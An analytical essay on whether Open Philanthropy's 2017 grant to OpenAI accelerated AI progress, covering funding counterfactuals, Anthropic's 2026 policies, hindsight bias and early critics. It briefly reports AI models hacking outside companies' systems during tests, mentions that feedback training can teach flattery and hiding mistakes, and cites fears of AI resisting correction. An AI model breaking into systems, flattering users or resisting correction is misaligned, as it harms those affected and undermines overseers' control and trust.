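Patel's transcript is garbled in the most important sentence, where Karnofsky says he *doesn't* look back on the grant as "one of the better grants we've made, not one of the worse ones". If the "don't" is a slip, he was calling it one of the better grants. If he meant "nor" where the transcript has "not", he was placing it somewhere in the middle. The first reading fits better, because he had just defended the grant and went on to say "But certainly" other things had not worked out. He doesn't express regret about the grant in either reading. Laing concluded from the answer that Karnofsky was very uncertain.

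Karnofsky was judging his own decision, and he didn't name the precedents or any choice that OpenAI had made differently because of him. He also spoke ten months before the board dismissed Altman, so he couldn't account for the loss of the seat.

He did give Patel a standard for judging such grants. For big decisions, he said, his staff try to understand the possible harms until further work would add little, and go ahead if the benefits still look larger. He wanted to avoid acting on a theory that a little more research would have shown to be wrong. If his staff did that research on acceleration in 2017, they didn't publish it.

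### Would someone less careful have taken the place?

Karnofsky's remark about the company that would have existed instead of OpenAI is a replacement argument. This kind of argument is more important to the defence of Anthropic. Its defenders argue that if its founders had never started it, people who worry less about AI would now have its customers, researchers and influence on lawmakers.

Karnofsky made a fuller case for a careful company six months later, in the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). After reminding listeners that he is married to Daniela Amodei, he said that a careful company at the frontier could pay for safety research on the best models, work out how to measure whether a model is dangerous, and be taken seriously when governments discuss regulation. He said such a company would matter even more later on, because the first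 company with very powerful AI might use it to make the next systems safe or just to build bigger ones faster.

He also said plainly that a company that cares mainly about profit and winning does harm. It takes the place of someone who could have put the same talent and money to better use, and it leaves everyone with less time. Even a careful company has to put some weight on success, or it will be too far behind to matter. He called the question "a tough one" and didn't recommend that people start AI companies.

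The argument works best if only a fixed number of companies can compete at the frontier, so that a careful company keeps a careless one out. But OpenAI and Google carried on after Anthropic appeared, and Musk started xAI two years later. When the field can grow, a careful company is one more competitor, and the others have to move faster to stay ahead of it. Anthropic's founders also left OpenAI with fewer people who shared their concerns. If safety-minded staff made OpenAI more careful, their departure is a harm to weigh against any benefit from Anthropic.

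Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, assumes that many others can build powerful AI, and argues that how they build it therefore "matters enormously". He says Anthropic can change how they build it by setting an example, in what the company calls a race to the top. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

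In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this tactic, with some reservations, but objects to the strategy. He argues that to lead by example, Anthropic also has to race to build superintelligence, which draws other companies into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because Anthropic's practices are still far from adequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

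### How Anthropic behaved in 2026

If the replacement argument is right, Anthropic will behave better than a typical competitor when doing so hurts its business. The evidence from its conduct in 2026 is mixed.

The best evidence against the argument comes from February, when Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must add as its models become more capable. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the new version dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that stops while others continue may lose its place to them. But competitors at the frontier are usually close behind, and that is when outsiders would most want a careful company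 to act differently from the rest.

Anthropic has asked for laws that would bind it as well as its competitors. It backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. In June, Amodei also called for mandatory testing by outside experts and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. A company that cared only about winning probably wouldn't ask for such an agency, although a large company can afford the tests more easily than a small one.

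In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators in AI companies, common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and agreements with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Anthropic committed itself only to the first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, described the evaluators' access as permanent. They are to have the same access as employees, so they can check whether Anthropic follows its own rules, report incidents and examine models during training.

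Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the best evidence for the race to the top, because a competitor publicly committed to copying a safety practice that Anthropic had adopted voluntarily. But it's only a promise, and it came after months of incidents that had given OpenAI its own reasons to accept scrutiny.

Anthropic also gives up much less under the commitment than it would under a pause. Amodei said he wasn't asking companies to stop training models, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and any new capability could help justify a higher price. It had also just disclosed that one of its models had hacked outside systems, after Claude models broke into three companies' systems during tests.

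That week Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*. Anthropic replied that its models had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry. Coxon is only one former employee, but he had worked at both companies, and the replacement argument depends on an important difference between them.

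In February Anthropic dropped its promise to stop alone, and in September it asked everyone to slow down together. A defender can say the two are consistent if Anthropic believes that slowing down alone would achieve nothing. But then most of the benefit of having a careful company depends on persuading its competitors and governments, and so far the others have agreed to little beyond the evaluators. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Mowshowitz replies that it sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't.

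The evaluators could provide better evidence than either of them. If they found a serious problem and Anthropic held back a model while a competitor was equally advanced, Anthropic would be doing something its February policy no longer requires. If OpenAI's evaluators were free to publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, Anthropic's example would have changed more than what OpenAI says in public.

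## How much a grant can have sped up AI

Greenblatt and Laing argued about speed-ups of 0.001% and 0.1%, but neither tried to work out the real figure for the OpenAI grant. The effect of the money alone can be roughly estimated, because OpenAI was a charity at the time and its tax returns are public. A grant can also attract staff, make a company look respectable, pay for research that other developers use, or help create tests that developers try to score well on. Those effects are harder to estimate, and some may be larger.

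### What $30 million bought

According to a widely repeated figure, OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. That would put its total expenses at about $32 million, so the $30 million grant would have lasted 11 months. The tax data in ProPublica's *Openai Inc* show a lower total of $28.7 million, which would stretch the grant to 12.6 months. But OpenAI spent $51.5 million in 2018, and at that rate the grant would have lasted only seven months. Open Philanthropy had promised the money in three yearly instalments, so the true figure is probably between the 2017 and 2018 estimates.

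The same returns show $130.5 million in donations from 2016 to 2019. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) puts donations in OpenAI's first four years at about $137 million, roughly a third of it from Musk. Musk testified that he gave $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (2026). If Open Philanthropy paid its grant in full by the end of 2019, it supplied 22% or 23% of the donations, depending on which total is used. That is not much less than Musk's share.

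Emails that OpenAI (2024) published during its dispute with Musk give some idea of what this much money could do. In June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. The next month he wanted to go from 600 GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculating in training) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought this would cost at most $12 million up front and another $5–6 million to run over the next year. Open Philanthropy's grant could have paid for all of it, with $12 million left over.

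The grant wasn't trivial by the standards of 2017, though OpenAI now spends that much in hours. But it was a tiny part of what the founders thought they would eventually need. Sutskever believed that less than $10 billion of hardware would be enough to build artificial general intelligence, and the grant was 0.3% of that upper limit.

### From months of money to months of AI

Twelve months of funding don't bring powerful AI twelve months closer. Other donors or investors might have paid instead, and other laboratories would have carried on without OpenAI. A simple formula allows for both:

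acceleration = months bought × (1 − replacement) × field share

Replacement is the proportion of the money that OpenAI would have found elsewhere. The field share is the proportion of OpenAI's delay that would have carried over to the whole field. If a ten-month delay at OpenAI had delayed powerful AI by one month, the field share would be 10%.

Suppose the grant paid for 11 months of OpenAI's work, OpenAI would have replaced 80% of the money from other sources, and OpenAI accounted for 10% of the field's progress. The grant would then have sped up AI by 11 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.22 months, or about a week. Using the figure from the tax data gives eight days.

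| Months bought | Replacement | Field share | Acceleration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 | 95% | 5% | 13 hours |
| 11 | 80% | 10% | 1 week |
| 12.6 | 80% | 10% | 8 days |
| 12.6 | 50% | 30% | 8 weeks |
| 12.6 | 20% | 50% | 5 months |
| 12.6 | 150% | 10% | 19 days *slower* |

The figures in the first column are fairly certain because they come from tax returns. The other two inputs are guesses, and nearly all of the disagreement comes from them. Someone who thinks the grant sped up AI by months has to believe both that OpenAI would have struggled to replace the money and that the rest of the field depended heavily on OpenAI.

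### Would OpenAI have found the money elsewhere?

Moskovitz, whose foundation paid for the grant, looked back at messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky. He concluded that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have run low on money sooner, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm earlier. Alternatively, its first donors might have given more. He saw effectively no chance that OpenAI wouldn't have started, since it had already been running for more than a year. He remembered Altman's attitude as a friendly invitation to join in, with "no worries if not".

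Moskovitz hopes that the grant slowed acceleration. He could be right, because while OpenAI could run on donations, it had less reason to create a company that could take investors' money, and that company brought in $1 billion from Microsoft. In the formula, this is replacement of more than 100%. The last row of the table gives an example, in which OpenAI without the grant would have lost $30 million in donations and raised $45 million from others.

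The tax returns support part of his account. OpenAI had only $6.5 million in cash at the end of 2017, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. Without the first $10 million instalment, and with everything else unchanged, it would have run out of cash in November. It would have had to cut spending or raise money about ten months before it registered its for-profit company in September 2018. Brockman's notes on a July 2017 meeting record that he, Sutskever and Musk already thought a nonprofit might no longer be the right structure.

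But autumn 2017 was a bad time for OpenAI to need money. OpenAI (2025) alleged in a court pleading that Musk had demanded a majority of the shares and control of the new company, and that the others refused. He then told them he would "no longer fund OpenAI" until they made a firm commitment to stay. This is one party's account, though it quotes his emails. In July, he had told Brockman to do what was needed about GPUs. So if a grant had not been made, other money might have replaced much of it in the summer, but far less a few months later.

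Outside investors weren't obviously ready to fund OpenAI either. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, testified that most people at his company were "very skeptical" about the claims for AI when he was deciding whether to invest in OpenAI, according to WTOP News' *Could anything but profit steer AI?* (2026). Microsoft invested in 2019, after OpenAI had built its first large language models, and might well have said no in 2017. The trial didn't settle any of this, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits.

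A third possibility is that OpenAI would have given in to Musk, who proposed in late 2017 and early 2018 that Tesla absorb it. If the founders had had only a few weeks' cash, they might have found that harder to refuse. Tesla could have paid for far more computing power, but Musk might have put the researchers to work on self-driving cars, and some of them would probably have left. It's hard to say whether this would have sped up AI or slowed it down. Nobody has shown that the grant influenced the founders' refusal, though the timing makes it plausible.

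Later money is harder to trace. In 2018 OpenAI received $20 million that a donor had pledged the year before. Siviq's copy of the return doesn't identify the donor. The sum equals the last two instalments of Open Philanthropy's grant, so Open Philanthropy may have paid early, but another donor could have given the same amount. OpenAI ended 2018 with $18.9 million in cash, so without the $20 million it would have run out by the end of the year unless it had spent less or raised the money elsewhere.

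Another objection to Moskovitz's account is that research doesn't progress smoothly. Money buys attempts, and one lucky attempt can attract much more money. One participant in the debate compared this to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a spectacular model. A laboratory with $100 million then has a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). An extra $30 million raises that chance to 73%. If the laboratory can raise $1 billion anyway, it will almost certainly succeed, and the $30 million makes no noticeable difference.

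A board member of Vicarious who had watched it raise money thought the urn was a bad analogy. Vicarious was purely a research laboratory for most of its life, and it needed some modest results along the way and an investor who liked its story. Before its money ran out, OpenAI needed only a model good enough to attract another $30 million, at whatever valuation it could get, rather than one good enough to attract $1 billion.

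I find this reply fairly convincing about whether OpenAI would have survived, but less convincing about timing, since a lab that has to raise money every few months may drop an expensive experiment just before it works. The cash figures also make 95% replacement look too high to me. I think 50% to 90% is more likely, though I take seriously the chance that Moskovitz is right and the effect went the other way.

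### Would the rest of the field have waited?

OpenAI was a small laboratory in 2017. Sutskever estimated that Google Brain alone had around 100,000 GPUs, more than 150 times as many as OpenAI, and that Facebook's AI laboratory had 15,000 to 20,000. If OpenAI had halted for a month, these laboratories would have kept working, and OpenAI could have learned from what they published in the meantime.

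A delay that early might also have shrunk over time. OpenAI released GPT-1, its first large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, in 2018. GPT-3 followed in 2020 and took more than 17,000 times as much computing power, according to OpenAI's court filing. Investors provided most of the money for that increase. If the arrival of powerful AI depends mostly on when someone can afford enough chips, losing a few months in 2017 may hardly change the date.

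The argument for a high field share is that OpenAI changed what its competitors did. Google had the researchers and the chips but didn't release a rival to ChatGPT until ChatGPT had become very popular. If the industry was waiting for proof that people wanted such products, a delay at OpenAI would have delayed everyone's spending too. But other companies were already training large language models by then, so one of them would probably have supplied that proof soon. A field share of 10% seems reasonable for a grant made in 2017, and even 30% doesn't seem absurd. Defending 50% would require evidence that Google would have kept holding back for years.

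### Staff

Greenblatt guessed that altruistically motivated staff at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by six months to three years, though he thought most of them would have worked there without the grant. He published no calculation, so the range is best read as an informed impression.

Even so, his guess shows why recruits could be important. If the grant was responsible for 5% of the effect, it brought powerful AI forward by nine days to eight weeks. At 1%, the range is two to 11 days. The grant would have to account for only a few of these recruits to speed up AI as much as it did in the formula's central example.

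A recruit's effect on the pace of AI development depends on who would have taken the job instead and what the recruit would have done otherwise. Olah and Tom Brown both came from Google's laboratories, where they could have worked on advanced models, so their moves sped up the field only if they achieved more at OpenAI than they would have at Google. Recruiting a graduate student who would otherwise have studied safety at a university, or worked outside AI, would make a bigger difference.

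OpenAI could attract idealists before it had Open Philanthropy's approval. Brockman offered jobs to ten leading researchers at a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid them, and nine accepted, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. But most of OpenAI's early staff joined later. In July 2017 Sutskever counted 55 people and planned for 200 by January 2020. The grant could have influenced many of those who joined in between, through the endorsement effect that Fowler complained about, but I know of no survey showing how many.

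Adding the full effect of recruits to the full effect of money would count some of it twice, because pay made up about half of OpenAI's expenses in 2017, so part of the $30 million paid for staff. A funder's approval may also impress investors, but that effect was probably small for OpenAI. Microsoft was looking for a way to compete with Google in AI research, according to WTOP News, and OpenAI had better-known backers than Open Philanthropy from the start.

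### Training on human feedback

Published research can speed up AI no matter where its authors work, because competitors can read it. The most debated example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Christiano helped develop at OpenAI.

A language model first learns to predict text. If someone asks it for a recipe at this stage, it may continue with more requests for recipes, since lists of requests also occur on the internet. To train the model on human feedback, a company has it write several answers to the same question and asks people which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. The chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is usually modeled as 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a two-point lead means 88%. The company then adjusts the language model to produce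 answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for differing too much from its earlier writing.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version of the method in June 2017, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip using about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips, which took less than an hour. Writing a formula by hand to score backflips would have been hard. OpenAI later used the method to train language models to summarize text, and then to follow instructions in general. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of its InstructGPT model, which has 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

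In January 2023 Christiano defended this work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study harder cases, such as tasks where people can't tell whether an answer is good. He also thought the method had so far made little difference to AI companies' profits, because training a model to imitate good examples worked nearly as well. He expected the method to become more important, but argued that the more important it became, the more certain it was that someone would have developed it anyway. He expected safety researchers in general to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities, since there were few of them and they weren't trying to speed anything up.

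Critics reply that he underestimated ChatGPT. They argue that it set off the rush of investment, and that human feedback made it pleasant and reliable enough for ordinary people to use. Even a modest improvement, in their view, could have decided whether it became a sensation. The InstructGPT results partly support both sides. Training GPT-3 to imitate good examples improved its answers considerably, and human feedback then improved them further. But the results can't show how many people would have used a chatbot with only the first improvement.

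Christiano also argued that holding back the method might have caused trouble later. If chatbots had remained clumsy, people would have underestimated the underlying models, and progress would have been more sudden once somebody found out how to use them properly. But this argument could be used to excuse almost any capabilities work. It also depends on the gap between what the models could do and what people got out of them closing quickly later on. If the gap closed slowly, or closed after governments and safety researchers had used the extra time well, the delay would still have been worthwhile.

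Some critics also doubt that the method improves safety much. It rewards answers that people like, so it can teach a model to flatter them or to hide its mistakes. Christiano himself didn't think progress on human feedback should automatically count as progress on alignment.

I think others would have done much of this work without the grant. DeepMind researchers helped write the 2017 paper, and any company selling a chatbot would soon have wanted to train it on its users' preferences. The work may have brought usable chatbots forward by months, but I find several years hard to believe.

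Open Philanthropy's share of that is even smaller. The first paper appeared only three months after the grant, so the grant can hardly have made it possible, though it may have paid for some of the later work. But Karnofsky joined the board partly to argue for more alignment research, and human feedback was a large part of what OpenAI's alignment researchers did. If he succeeded, the grant's defenders have a problem, because the same work produced some of the benefit they claim and some of the acceleration critics complain about.

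### Benchmarks as targets

A benchmark can speed up developers in two ways. They can use it to choose between methods, and a good score can persuade investors and recruits that a method works. The best-known case is ImageNet, a contest in recognizing objects in photographs. In 2012 a neural network built by Sutskever and two colleagues had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up, and much of the field switched to neural networks within a few years. The contest made the result hard to ignore, but the method also needed fast chips, and the researchers might have convinced people some other way.

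The Musk trial produced a more detailed example. OpenAI was testing its methods on the video game Dota 2, and on 11 August 2017 its system beat some of the world's best players in one-on-one matches. That night Musk wrote that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event". Sutskever testified that the discussion about a for-profit company began with the victory, according to WTOP News. But Brockman's notes show the founders were discussing OpenAI's structure four weeks earlier. The win seems to have added urgency to a plan they already had.

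Besides giving OpenAI a score to advertise, Dota helped it decide what to spend money on. In June 2017, Sutskever reported that OpenAI's Dota system played better with more computing power, and he used this to argue for a bigger cluster. But Dota was an existing game, and no safety funder had to pay anyone to create it.

For the benchmarks that safety funders did pay for, the evidence is thinner. OpenAI paid for most of FrontierMath, which suggests it expected to gain something, though that could have been publicity. Rising scores are weak evidence that a benchmark sped up progress, because people tend to write benchmarks for tasks on which they already expect progress. A better study would compare pairs of similar tasks, only one of which had a public benchmark, and test the models on new problems of both kinds. If models improved faster on the tasks with a benchmark, including on the new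 problems, that would be good evidence of acceleration. If they improved only on the published problems, the developers' work on the benchmark would mostly have been wasted.

Here too, AI companies would probably have got much of the benefit of a grant-funded benchmark without the grant. They can write their own tests or buy them from companies like Mechanize, and they can keep those tests private. A public benchmark saves them some of the cost of writing or buying tests. Unlike a private test, it also lets outsiders see how far each company has got.

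### When everyone seems to have caused everything

Suppose a model needs a donor, a laboratory and a chip supplier, and losing any one of them would delay it by 12 months. Critics can truthfully say of each one that it brought the model forward by 12 months. Adding those claims gives 36 months, although the three jointly sped it up by only 12. Estimates like Greenblatt's risk the same double counting. OpenAI's altruistic staff may have sped up AI by a year or more, and so may Microsoft's money, but the two figures overlap because the speedup required both the staff and the money.

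The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a joint result by supposing that the contributors arrive one at a time, crediting each with the change that arrival makes, and averaging the credit over every possible order. When three contributors are all necessary, the last to arrive gets all the credit. Each is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of four months out of the total of 12.

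The opposite problem arises when contributors can replace each other. Suppose the laboratory needs only one of two donors, Alice and Ben, and both give. If either had refused, the other's money would have been enough, so neither seems to have caused anything. Yet if both had refused, the model would have arrived 12 months later.

Alice, Ben and the laboratory can arrive in six orders. The laboratory completes the set in four of them, Alice in one and Ben in one. The laboratory's Shapley value is therefore eight months, and each donor's is two.

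This example is closer to the OpenAI grant than the first example is. Moskovitz says other money would have come, and Tallinn believes venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he hadn't. Both may be right about their own decisions. But if every donor reasons that somebody else would have paid, a laboratory can raise all the money it needs from people who each think they made no difference.

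One problem with Shapley values is that they depend on which contributors are included. Adding Nvidia, or the Google researchers who invented the design behind today's language models, would shrink everyone else's share. Calculating the values also requires estimating what each possible group of contributors could have achieved without the others, which is even harder than estimating one counterfactual. And a donor deciding whether to give should still ask what the gift will change, because refusing helps nobody if it has no effect.

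The exception is when donors can decide together. Alice and Ben could have prevented the whole 12 months if they had talked to each other and both refused. Few people were giving large sums to AI safety in 2017, and many of them knew one another. If the other likely donors shared Open Philanthropy's worries and would have listened to its objections, their money shouldn't count as replacement. Microsoft's money should still count, because Microsoft would have invested whatever the donors said.

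## What a funder could have foreseen

The estimate that the OpenAI grant sped up AI by about a week relies on tax returns, court evidence and nine years of later events. Open Philanthropy had none of this in March 2017. Whether it should have seen the danger anyway depends on what people knew then. Memory is a poor guide to that, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was.

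### How the outcome distorts judgement

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a short passage about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence saying which outcome had occurred, but it named a different outcome for each group, so it was false for three of them. On average, students who read only the passage gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%.

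Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, using four events. The reported outcome seemed more likely in all 24, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Students who read that the British had won also thought it important that British officers had learned caution from early defeats, while those who read that the Gurkhas had won considered this fairly unimportant. In a second experiment, he asked students to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, but they still overestimated what they would have known.

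Other researchers have had mixed success repeating this result. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success, a 2021 study with 890 people, and two failures. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small overall effect (a correlation of 0.17, where 0 means no effect). The bias is probably real, but it is too small to justify dismissing every criticism made after the event.

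Outcome bias is a related mistake, in which people rate the same decision more highly when it happens to work out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in 1988 by asking 20 students to judge 15 medical decisions. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, tried one of the cases on 692 people. A 55-year-old man with chest pain can have an operation that would raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Even if only survivors can expect to reach 70, he gains on average, because a 92% chance of 15 more years is equivalent to 13.8 years, compared with 10 without the operation. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the decision to operate 1.78 on average if they read that the operation succeeded and 0.68 if they read that it failed. The 44 people who said that the outcome shouldn't count showed the same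 bias, with averages of 1.71 and 0.96.

These participants knew the exact risk, so they can't have been misremembering it. Similarly, someone could agree that the OpenAI grant had a good chance of making OpenAI safer and still think worse of the grant because the board seat is gone.

The experiment closest to the dispute about the grant is in Kamin and Rachlinski's *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), which asked 76 Stanford students whether the city of Duluth should pay an operator to watch a drawbridge in winter and raise it if debris threatened to block the river. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so hiring one made sense if the chance of a flood was above 10% a year. Some students heard the evidence at a planning hearing before any flood, and six of these 25 (24%) wanted the operator. The rest heard nearly the same evidence at a trial after a flood,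 and 29 of these 51 (57%) held the city responsible for not hiring one. For about half of the trial group, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently, but this had almost no effect.

If such warnings don't help, the best evidence of what a funder could have foreseen is what people wrote before the event. Their later recollections are much weaker evidence, even when honest. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein et al., 2016) describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's trip to China and the Soviet Union. After the trip, people who had thought it unlikely that Nixon would meet Mao recalled having thought it likely.

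Still, Sanchirico (2003) points out in *Finding Error* that it is rational to give outcomes some weight when judging what others believed. Suppose half of all AI laboratories are careful and have a 25% chance of neglecting safety, while the other half are careless and have a 75% chance. If a laboratory then neglects safety, our estimate of the chance that it was careless from the start should rise from 50% to 75%. But this is evidence about the laboratory, and a visitor in 2017 may have had no way to tell which kind it was.

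### Warnings from before the grant

The blogger Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* in 2015, days after OpenAI was founded. Sam Altman had said that anything OpenAI developed would be available to everyone. Alexander compared this to mailing every household instructions for building a nuclear bomb from car parts, when a slight mistake in building it would blow up half the world.

In his argument, Dr. Good will test an AI until he's confident that it's safe, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Dr. Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. Dr. Good's best hope is that the cleverest researchers join him and give him a lead, but if he publishes his work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on.

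Alexander thought two further possibilities made this worse. AI might go from the intelligence of a cow to far beyond that of people within weeks (a "hard takeoff"), which would leave no time for a balance of power to form between many AIs. A powerful AI might also pursue a goal its makers had not intended, then resist correction. He agreed that if progress was slow and control was easy, openness would help stop one company from gaining too much power, but he didn't think that benefit justified the risk.

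He ended less confidently. People in the field had given him the impression that competition was heating up, and he wondered if OpenAI was an act of desperation by people who wanted at least some safety research to happen. His biggest hope was that the founders knew something he didn't. A funder could have taken this as a reason to stay away from OpenAI or to get on its board.

Others disagreed about openness at the time. A personal blog post, *Will OpenAI Inadvertently Create the Problem It Is Trying to Solve* (2015), also compared open AI to open nuclear technology, and the blogger wrote that he hadn't worried about killer AI until OpenAI existed. *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) replied to Alexander that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources, so careless people couldn't simply build it at home from published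 code. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that AI safety researchers were divided, partly because many feared leaving such power in a few hands.

Open Philanthropy knew of Alexander's warning, since its grant page lists the post as a source. Its own disagreement with OpenAI about openness had faded by the time of the grant, which addressed the worry that OpenAI would share too much. The risk of a race remained, because a company that keeps its work secret can still push others to move faster.

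The idea that speeding up AI might be harmful wasn't new to Open Philanthropy either. Eighteen months before the grant, Beckstead (2015), in *Differential Technological Development*, set out the organisation's early thinking about which kinds of progress it might be better to have sooner or later. Its staff first investigated the effect of speeding up progress toward advanced AI. A LessWrong reader who shared the post in *Differential Technology Development* explained that it included a simple model, in which readers could enter their own assumptions about the benefits of friendly AI and the harms of unfriendly AI and see whether faster progress was worthwhile. Open Philanthropy presumed by default that technological development is good, and it thought its ability to predict such things was very limited. But it had a framework for asking about acceleration, and by 2016 it also had more reason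 to use it. Karnofsky, in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that year that Open Philanthropy was placing a larger "bet" on this cause than on any other.

### Hoffman's objections

The most detailed early criticism of the grant itself is Ben Hoffman's *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. Readers were commenting on it by 3 April 2017, just after the grant became public. It came too late to influence the decision, but Open Philanthropy had planned to pay in three yearly instalments. Hoffman used only information that Open Philanthropy also had.

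He thought that if OpenAI's research was relevant to superintelligence, OpenAI made a race with DeepMind more likely. DeepMind on its own could stop and check its work when it got close to something dangerous. With a credible competitor, each team would fear that the other might be first and less careful, and so would be tempted to skip safety steps. The other team would notice and hurry too. OpenAI's published results would also help new competitors, who might not care about safety at all.

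If the research wasn't relevant, which Hoffman thought more likely, the harm would be that OpenAI attracted money, researchers and public attention that groups such as MIRI needed for the harder long-run problems. The grant would also take up Karnofsky's time. Hoffman thought OpenAI was doing good capabilities research and also employed people who sincerely cared about safety, but he couldn't see why both belonged in one organisation. Nobody he had asked would defend OpenAI's original plan as their own opinion. He said he wouldn't be surprised if he changed his mind.

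His readers found real weaknesses in this argument. Several pointed out that Google Brain, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had been doing advanced research before OpenAI existed, so there had never been a two-party contest for OpenAI to disrupt. Andrew Schreiber agreed that a race was beginning but thought OpenAI's part in it was tiny compared with that of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had beaten a Korean Go champion and alarmed governments in Asia. Another reader thought safety ideas would get a better hearing from an organisation that also did excellent capabilities research. One who claimed to know people close to OpenAI said it was open in name only.

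### Which predictions came true

Neither Alexander nor Hoffman gave a probability or a date for his main predictions, so scoring them takes some judgement.

| Prediction | Made by | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI will make a race between companies more likely | Hoffman | Mostly true, but its share of the blame is unclear |
| OpenAI will give dangerous AI to careless people | Alexander | Mostly false |
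| Powerful AI will be hard to control | Alexander | Partly true |
| AI could shoot past people within weeks | Alexander | Hasn't happened, could still |
| OpenAI's research probably isn't relevant to superintelligence | Hoffman | Looks false |
| Long-run safety groups will struggle to raise money | Hoffman | False for the field as a whole |
| Safety groups will struggle to attract talent | Hoffman | Too vague |
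| Safety and capabilities work don't belong together | Hoffman | Too vague |

The critics' most accurate prediction was that AI companies would race each other. OpenAI became a leading competitor, Google rushed to release a rival to ChatGPT, and by September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were both saying that companies needed to slow down. But Hoffman expected rivals to build on OpenAI's published work, and the most important new one, Anthropic, was founded by former OpenAI staff.

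OpenAI turned out to be much less open than Alexander had feared. In 2019 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticised it for going "against the trend of full release" with a language model, according to ACM SIGAI, a computing society's AI group. OpenAI did not release its strongest later models for download. The danger Alexander described does exist, since many people can now download powerful models, but OpenAI isn't its main source. The best of these models come from China, according to *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a more recent post on his blog.

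In OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, AI systems did something nobody had asked them to do. But OpenAI could still stop the models and change them, which Alexander had feared people wouldn't be able to do. He also suspected that after a few basic discoveries, researchers would mostly need to make their systems bigger, and OpenAI's language models did improve largely this way. But the bigger systems needed enormous computing power, as Hibbard had said, so Dr. Amoral would have needed billions of dollars as well as the plans.

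Safety groups had much more money in 2025 than in 2017, mostly from the funder Hoffman was criticising. Perhaps they would have had even more without OpenAI, but he had predicted that they would have difficulty raising money, and MIRI received its own grant within months.

Of Hoffman's two possibilities, the one he thought less likely therefore turned out to be right. Neither he nor Alexander predicted the events that critics of the grant now cite most: OpenAI creating a for-profit company, releasing a hugely popular chatbot and losing a group of its safety-minded staff to a new competitor.

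### The critics who were wrong

People still read Hoffman's post partly because OpenAI became important. If OpenAI had run out of money in 2019, hardly anyone would remember that he had objected. A fair test of whether a funder should have listened to him has to include the warnings that did not come true.

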